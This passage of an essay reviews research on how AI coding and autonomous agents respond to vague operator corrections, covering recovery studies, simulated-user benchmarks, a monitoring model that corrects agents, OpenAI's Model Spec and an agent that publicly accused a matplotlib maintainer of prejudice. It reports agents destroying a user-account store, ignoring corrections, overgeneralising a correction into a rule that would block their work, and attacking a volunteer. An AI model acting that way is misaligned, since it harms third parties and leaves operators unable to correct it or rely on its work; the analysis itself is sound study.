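A more detailed correction can fail too. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent's changes replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data. The developer, swearing at length, told the agent this, but its next changes would have deleted the store again. The agent then wrote that it needed to stop touching that configuration "entirely". This was sensible in an emergency, but as a lasting rule it would have kept the agent from doing the job, much like the overgeneralised memory notes in *The Memory Trap*.

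Some indirect evidence suggests that problems persist across sessions. When one session contained an episode, the next session in the same repository contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. The agent may have lost the developer's corrections between sessions, but harder projects or developers who complain more would produce the same pattern.

The closest thing to a measured recovery rate comes from *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta in which a second model monitored coding agents. When it detected a fault, it inserted a correction into the agent's context. In one example, a developer had asked for a particular review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started reading the code directly instead. The correction named the tool and the setting, and the agent then used them.

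A judge model counted the agent as recovered if it made progress and didn't repeat the fault in the next 15 steps. For agents that had ignored instructions or made changes nobody requested, the results were:

| Corrections in the conversation | Cases | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,627 | 88% |
| Several | 1,415 | 79% |

The researchers also read a sample of failed recoveries, covering all kinds of fault, and found that the agent had ignored the correction in 37% of them.

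These recovery rates overstate the effect of the corrections, because some agents would have recovered anyway. In a separate comparison, the watching model found a fault in 15.1% of its checks when it could correct the agent and in 18.6% when it could only observe. So the corrections helped, but by much less than an 88% recovery rate suggests. A model that had just diagnosed the fault wrote these corrections, and it listed what to do and what to avoid. A person's five-word remark would presumably help less, though nobody has compared the two.

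### Counting corrections with simulated users

A log records one agent's response to one developer, so researchers compare agents by replaying tasks with a language model playing the developer. Several of these replays use SWE-chat sessions.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions. Their simulated user knows what the original developer wanted and when that person stepped in, and speaks up only if the new agent's work calls for it. The score for each run is:

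User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A correction is a statement that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, while a nudge is only a hint of doubt. A run with two corrections and three nudges scores 2.6. Average scores ranged from 1.38 for Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful of seven models, to 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, the least successful. The correlation between average score and task success across the seven models was −0.92.

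Stronger agents therefore needed less correcting, but this doesn't show that they made better use of each correction. An agent that ignores a complaint and receives it again scores the same as one that makes two separate mistakes. The formula also weights messages by how openly they criticise, not by how much information they give the agent. "You should act more professional" would probably count in full, while a hint that pointed to the faulty line would count for a fifth as much.

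*SWE-WhatIf*, by Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), counts every message the simulated user sends after the opening request, whether or not it is a complaint. It multiplies the share of goals the agent met, s, by a ratio that compares the real session with the replay:

Burden-adjusted success = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

Suppose the agent meets 80% of the goals, and the real developer sent five messages after the first. If the simulated user sends seven, the score is 80% × 6/8, or 60%. If it sends three, the score is 120%.

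In 89 sessions, the researchers told one agent to repeat the actions the real developer had objected to and another to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them had a win rate of 66%, where 50% would mean no difference. The instructions were specific because a model had extracted them from the recorded complaints. The result suggests that an agent does better when it is told precisely what its user dislikes, although the experiment mainly tested the simulator.

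Simulated users also complain at the wrong times. In 52% of replays, the SWE-WhatIf simulator asked at least once for extra work that the real developer never requested. In 96% of replays, the SWE-Together simulator at least once let the agent continue where the real developer had stepped in. These figures rely on another model's labels, but they suggest that the number of corrections depends a good deal on who or what plays the user. Wu and colleagues had found their simulator convincing because people comparing it with real users mistook it for the real one 46% of the time.

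*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user, such as a student who needs explanations or a shop owner who can't install software. The user reveals extra requirements in stages. If the agent doesn't meet one, the user says what is missing and normally withholds the next requirement until the agent has fixed the problem. To pass, the agent must produce working software and meet every extra requirement. The number of corrections isn't scored. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 48 of 100 tasks.

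In its examples, corrections worked when the omission was small and easy to inspect. An agent that had listed its changed files in the wrong format fixed the list after one clarification. Other agents met a new demand but no longer met the old one. One had to show a shop owner that its changes were reversible, and after it tested the reversal, its original fix was gone.

The user can also be wrong. In one session the agent had made the fix and passed its tests, but the simulated user kept objecting that it saw no changes. The agent spent three turns checking the same unchanged files. It finally said it couldn't explain what the user was seeing, which was more honest than apologising for an invented fault.

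Two experiments come close to comparing terse users with more forthcoming ones. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) bases its terse user on the developers in SWE-chat who issue short, exacting corrections. This user starts with a vague request and adds requirements one at a time. The two best models solved about half of 75 tasks when they had full instructions from the start, and about a quarter with the terse user. Forgotten requirements made up roughly a third of the causes of failure, and misinterpretations about 14%.

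The researchers then replaced the terse user with a neutral one that supplied the requirements when the agent asked. Four of the five models scored 3 to 7 percentage points higher, and the fifth scored slightly lower. Seven points is five of the 75 tasks, so the advantage is uncertain. In PersonaCodeBench, telling GPT-6 Luna all the extra requirements at the start raised its passes only from 19 to 20 out of 100.

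Both experiments test the effect of hearing a requirement late. Their simulated users are supposed to state each requirement clearly in the end, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator reports never saying more than "you should act more professional".

### What the logs leave out

When developers find a problem, they may edit the code themselves, undo a change with a button or close the session, and none of these actions appears in the conversation as a complaint. SWE-chat also misses sessions whose output the developer abandoned completely, because the logging tool publishes a session only with code the developer kept.

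Tang and colleagues selected episodes in which developers complained, so we can't tell from their percentages how often a vague instruction leads to a mistake. Suppose developers send 100 vague corrections and agents misread 40 of them. If the developers fix 30 of those mistakes without complaining and complain about the other 10, the study can find at most 10. It would also leave out the 60 corrections that the agents understood, so the 40% error rate couldn't be calculated from its data.

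Most corrections of code are technical. The developer can rerun the program and complain again if, for example, an animation still moves the wrong way. But if an agent insults someone on a website, that person isn't part of the agent's conversation with its operator, and the operator may never look at the page.

*Do Agents Repair When Challenged – or Just Reply?* (2026) examines a more social setting, a public forum where agents post comments. The researchers searched for replies such as "source?" or "that's wrong" and checked whether the original commenter came back to repair its comment. This was extremely rare by their strictest measure. Their keyword search may have missed some repairs, and an agent has less reason to obey a stranger on a forum than its own operator. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that agents handle criticism of their conduct as well as they handle a failing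 test.

If MJ Rathbun's log had been among the 20,574 sessions, GPT-5.4 would probably have recorded the operator's remark as an objection. It would have marked the resolution as unknown, whether or not the attack was still online, unless the operator later said they were satisfied.

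## When to infer, when to ask and when to act cautiously

An agent that receives the feedback "you should act more professional" may not know exactly what its operator meant. It can follow the wording narrowly, infer the operator's purpose and serve that, or ask. It can also take a step that suits several readings and is easy to undo, then tell the operator what it did. The choice depends mostly on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how easily the operator can answer a question.

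### Four policies for a vague correction

Following the wording narrowly makes an agent predictable. If an operator writes "stop swearing", the agent stops swearing, and the operator can see from its next message whether the correction worked. The agent doesn't guess at what the operator really wants, so it can't act on a wrong guess. *The Memory Trap* gives a good reason to value this, because its agents treated permission to skip questions about trivial chores as permission to send large payments unchecked.

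The policy works badly for "professional", which has no narrow reading. "Stop swearing" names an act, but an agent told to be more professional has to infer whether to change its tone or its conduct. An agent that tries to be literal will probably change its tone and leave the attack online, because a style word most readily affects a model's prose.

A good colleague would infer the purpose behind vague feedback, and the ability to do this is much of the reason for using an agent instead of a script. MJ Rathbun's operator presumably wanted fewer complaints, which was reason enough for the agent to stop accusing people of prejudice. But the same purpose would also justify steps the operator never asked for, such as writing to every maintainer the agent had ever argued with, withdrawing all its open pull requests or no longer reporting bugs.

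An agent can avoid much of this overreach by separating what it concludes from what it is entitled to do. A guess about the operator's purpose is a good enough reason to skip something optional, such as a second post about the maintainer, but a much weaker reason to start doing new things to other people. Before the agent stops doing something, it should also check whether that thing is part of its job. An agent run to find bugs, for example, shouldn't stop reporting them because of a guess.

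Asking the operator can resolve ambiguities that inference can't, because only the operator knows what they meant, or whether they had anything particular in mind. If the operator has seen only the complaints, a question might also prompt them to read the post.

People delegate work so that they don't have to answer questions about it, and this operator had already written "you respond, dont ask me". But that instruction was about routine replies, and the operator's later objection to how the agent behaved in one of those exchanges gave it better grounds for a question. It would still have been wise to ask only one, about whichever unknown would most change what the agent did next. The agent could wait to ask whether the correction also covered private messages until it had one to write, but a question about the post was more urgent because people were still reading it.

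An agent that takes a reversible step and reports it can keep working while leaving the final decision to the operator. It could replace the post with a short retraction, save the original and tell the operator where to find it. This would satisfy an operator who wanted the post gone, and one who didn't could restore it in a minute.

This depends on someone reading the report, and MJ Rathbun's operator supervised the agent as little as possible. Some steps are also harder to reverse than they look. An agent can restore a post it has taken down, but it can't unsend an apology or make people forget an accusation they have read. Expecting to be able to undo a step is therefore a fairly good reason to take something down, but a poor reason to publish something.

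### What agents gain by asking

Agents rarely ask questions in ordinary use, as the SWE-chat logs showed, but they can when the stakes are clear. In *The Memory Trap*, they mostly stopped asking only after their notes included a user's casual remark that they didn't need to ask. An operator who makes such a remark out of impatience with small questions may therefore stop getting important ones too.

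The measured benefits of asking are modest. In SWE-INTERACT, most models improved by only a few percentage points when a user answered their questions. In PersonaCodeBench, having every requirement from the start made almost no difference, and asking questions is unlikely to do much better than that.

Both experiments probably understate how much asking a question could help with a vague correction, because their simulated users would eventually have stated each requirement anyway. MJ Rathbun couldn't count on its operator to do that, so if it didn't ask about the post, it might never find out what the operator wanted.

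The downsides of asking are harder to see in these results because neither experiment penalizes the agent for taking up the user's time or irritating them, and a simulated user doesn't lose time or get irritated. An agent tuned only to solve more tasks in such a test would learn to ask far more often than a real operator would tolerate.

### OpenAI's rules for unclear instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and what third parties would plausibly want. If the intent was unclear, the model was to make a safe guess where it could, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. An agent unsure of its user's goals had to err on the side of caution and minimise the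 expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

OpenAI limits this kind of inference. When a user is having difficulties with a peer, the model may suggest ways to approach the peer, but it must never message that person itself. The model should also assume that people want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it doesn't bother them with trivial questions. That assumption alone would settle what part of the correction to MJ Rathbun meant, since few reasonable people want a program they run to keep accusing volunteers of prejudice.

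The 2025 version also required a scope of autonomy, which is an understanding between user and agent about which goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes terms that include a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the reservations. The agent must then keep to the agreed terms even if stepping outside them seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warned against making the scope too narrow, because a user who has to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of confirming everything.

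Every scope had to include a time after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. A 24-hour limit wouldn't have prevented MJ Rathbun's attack, which came eight hours into its work, but it would have stopped the agent 16 hours later and made the operator decide whether to let it continue.

OpenAI preferred side effects that are easy to reverse and told agents to back things up before taking steps they couldn't undo. If a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, the recommended response is to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The equivalent for a blog post is to retract it and keep a copy of the original.

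OpenAI's Spec ranks instructions from a developer, who builds an application, above messages from the user who talks to it, and a later message replaces an earlier one only if both have the same rank. This would have given an odd result here if the agent's software had passed its persona file to an OpenAI model as a developer instruction and the operator's remark as a user message. "Don't stand down" would have outranked "you should act more professional", even though one person was responsible for both.

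The agent may even have written "Don't stand down" itself. A model's own messages carry no authority under the Spec, but if the agent had saved that sentence in its persona file, it could later have read it as having a developer's authority. The rule about intent can resolve this, since the operator obviously expected the correction to have an effect. However, MJ Rathbun ran on several companies' models, and OpenAI's rules apply only to its own models.

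### The October 2026 version

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, compares this version with the previous one, of August 2026, and covers several changes that matter for corrections.

OpenAI moved its rule on side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to one that users can explicitly override. The same update requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the move, although the answer he got from an AI model was that it made no practical difference. An instruction like "respond how you want" is explicit but not specific, so it wouldn't have permitted a public attack on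 a named volunteer. Taking the attack down would need no such permission, because it would cause little harm to anyone and little trouble for the operator.

A new principle requires the model to follow the social and professional norms of the setting and to consider the people who appear in its work as well as the user. If an operator tells the agent to be "more professional" without saying what that means, the agent should therefore start from how matplotlib contributors are expected to treat the project's maintainers, rather than from general office manners.

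The October version also has rules on how the model uses what it remembers. The model should carry earlier corrections forward so that users don't have to repeat them. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a standing preference unless the user says so. A preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, or the action would be expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check before paying one whose bank details have changed.

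日本時事新聞 describes another OpenAI example, about how broadly to apply an earlier correction. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Ordering the cake straight away would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would apply it too broadly. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

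The cake problem is easy because the user is present and asking takes seconds. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the answers to many of the new examples are overdetermined, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. In a harder example, the user would be absent, delay would do damage, and two possible readings would call for opposite actions.

In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations nobody foresaw, but it also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision.

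The agent might reasonably predict that its operator would want the attack post gone after reading it. But if it erased every copy without telling the operator, it would be treating its prediction as the operator's decision. Taking the post down reversibly and reporting it leaves the decision with the operator, though the agent has still acted on a guess.

### How well models follow these rules

OpenAI released its first full set of tests of the Spec in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 separate points. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if the median grade was 6 or 7.

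| Model | Replies that followed the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The conversations don't cover agentic settings, which OpenAI tests internally. An operator therefore can't learn from the published figures whether a model keeps to an agreed scope while using tools or controls the side effects of its actions. There are fewer than three conversations per point on average, so even a separate score for handling ambiguous requests would be rough. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the scores don't reflect how often each situation comes up or how much it matters.

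The grader was also the model with the highest score, so it may have favoured replies like its own. People had checked the grading guidelines against sample replies, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The tests also predate the October rules on memory and side effects. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI, when it published those rules, admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

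Microsoft takes a different approach in the 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models that it released in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the draft as centred on keeping humans in control. Microsoft asked for comments on the draft and means it to guide models from 2027, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task, and that under it a model should fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

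An agent could use that ranking as a guide when it is unsure whether to carry on or stop and ask. MJ Rathbun's operator would have benefited if the agent had stopped submitting code until somebody had dealt with the post. But the ranking wouldn't have helped the agent decide whether to leave the post up or take it down, because both are equally compatible with human control. The agent would have had to compare the harm from wrongly leaving it up with the harm from wrongly taking it down.

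### Weighing a question against a guess

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that the agent thinks it 70% likely that its operator wants only a change of tone, and 30% likely that they also want the post withdrawn. Wrongly leaving the post up does 20 units of harm, counting both the harm to the person attacked and the operator's embarrassment. Wrongly taking it down does 2 units, because someone has to notice and restore it. Asking does 1 unit, whatever the answer is.

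| The agent's choice | Operator wants only a new tone (70%) | Operator also wants the post withdrawn (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | 0 | 20 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Take it down | 2 | 0 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should ask. If the penalty for asking were 3, perhaps because the operator is asleep or has made it clear that they hate interruptions, the agent should take the post down and tell the operator. Acting on the less likely reading is correct here because wrongly leaving the post up is ten times as bad as wrongly taking it down. An agent that picked the most probable interpretation would leave the post up, which is the worst of the three choices.

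The agent doesn't need a precise estimate of p, the probability that the operator wants the post withdrawn, because the best choice changes at only a few values of p. Leaving the post up has an expected loss of 20p, and taking it down has an expected loss of 2 × (1 − p).

| Chance that the operator wants the post withdrawn | If asking costs 1 | If asking costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Leave it up | Leave it up |
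| 5% to 9% | Ask | Leave it up |
| 9% to 50% | Ask | Take it down |
| Above 50% | Take it down | Take it down |

If asking carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask when its estimate is 10% and also when it is 45%. If the penalty is 3, it should never ask, because the expected penalty for guessing is at most about 1.8, at p = 1/11, where the other two options are equally good.

The result depends more on whose losses the agent counts. If it counted only its operator's annoyance and not the harm to the maintainer, the loss from wrongly leaving the post up might be 3 instead of 20. The expected loss from leaving it up would then be 0.9, slightly less than that from asking, so the agent would leave the accusation online. OpenAI's instruction to consider third parties can therefore reverse the decision even if the agent interprets the correction the same way.

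The table's figures also depend on the operator giving a useful answer. MJ Rathbun's operator might well have replied "respond how you want", and the agent would still have had to guess. If the operator gives a useful answer with probability q, and the agent takes the post down when it gets none, the expected loss from asking is 1 + (1 − q) × 1.4. This is less than the 1.4 for taking the post down without asking only if q is above 71%. If the operator usually dismisses questions, the agent should take the post down without asking.

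A reversible withdrawal can have an even lower expected loss. Suppose the operator loses 0.2 by reading a short report, and another 0.5 if they have to ask for the post back. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.55, which is lower than for asking. Withdrawing the post also prevents a harm that the simple example leaves out, since people can't keep reading the accusation while the agent waits for an answer. But if the operator never reads the report, a wrong withdrawal goes unnoticed and may lead to the full loss of 2.

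### Working through the correction to MJ Rathbun

Given these drawbacks, the agent can use a different policy for each of the five unknowns. It shouldn't need to ask about all of them, and for most it can choose something acceptable under any likely reading.

The agent should infer what it did wrong. It can't tell whether the operator meant its comment on the pull request or the post, but both make the same accusation, so it doesn't need to know. If the operator had been replying to a report on five unrelated disputes, the agent would have had to ask which one they meant.

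The agent should judge severity by what it did, not by how mildly a habitually terse operator phrased the feedback. It had publicly attacked a named person, so it should stop publishing and submitting code until it has dealt with the attack. If the operator was only mildly annoyed, the agent loses an hour or so of work by pausing. Carrying on as usual after something serious could do much more harm.

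The new standard should come from the setting. The agent could adopt the one Shambaugh gave it in public, which was to leave a comment asking for an explanation when it disagrees with a decision. It should also stop making claims about reviewers' motives. Doing both would satisfy an operator who wanted politeness, one who wanted fewer complaints and one who was appalled. It would also be compatible with "Don't stand down", as long as the agent stands its ground about the code.

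A wrong guess matters most when the agent is choosing a remedy, which is also where the operator's words are least helpful. The agent should replace the post with a retraction and keep the original. Shambaugh later wanted a public record of the affair, so the retraction should state plainly what the post had accused him of. The agent shouldn't write to him privately or contact his colleagues, because the correction doesn't authorise that and the agent can't take such messages back.

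The agent can apply the ban on personal attacks broadly and the rest of the feedback narrowly. Its operator would lose almost nothing if it never again speculated publicly about anyone's motives on any project, but would lose a lot if it became reluctant to report bugs. The agent should record this in a memory note, marked as its own interpretation, and revisit it the next time somebody rejects its code.

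It can then send its operator a single message:

> I've replaced my post accusing the matplotlib maintainer of prejudice with a retraction, and saved the original. From now on I'll argue about code and not about people. Do you want me to restore the post or do anything else about it?

The attack stays offline even if the operator ignores this message, which is most of what they wanted from an agent that doesn't ask questions. They also learn of the post accusing someone of prejudice, which they may not have known about. The agent shouldn't treat their silence as approval of anything beyond what it reported.

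An operator who had read the post could have spared the agent nearly all of this with one more sentence:

> You should act more professional. Before you do anything else, replace your post about the matplotlib maintainer with a retraction. From now on, criticise code but never the motives of the people who review it.

The added sentence identifies the post as the fault and the retraction as the remedy. "Before you do anything else" shows how serious the matter is, and the last part sets a standard and specifies whom it protects and how long it applies. An operator could also have written "Retract the post, and never attack your reviewers again," which is under ten words. An operator who had seen only the complaints couldn't have written either version, but could have written "Stop, and send me everything you've published about this."
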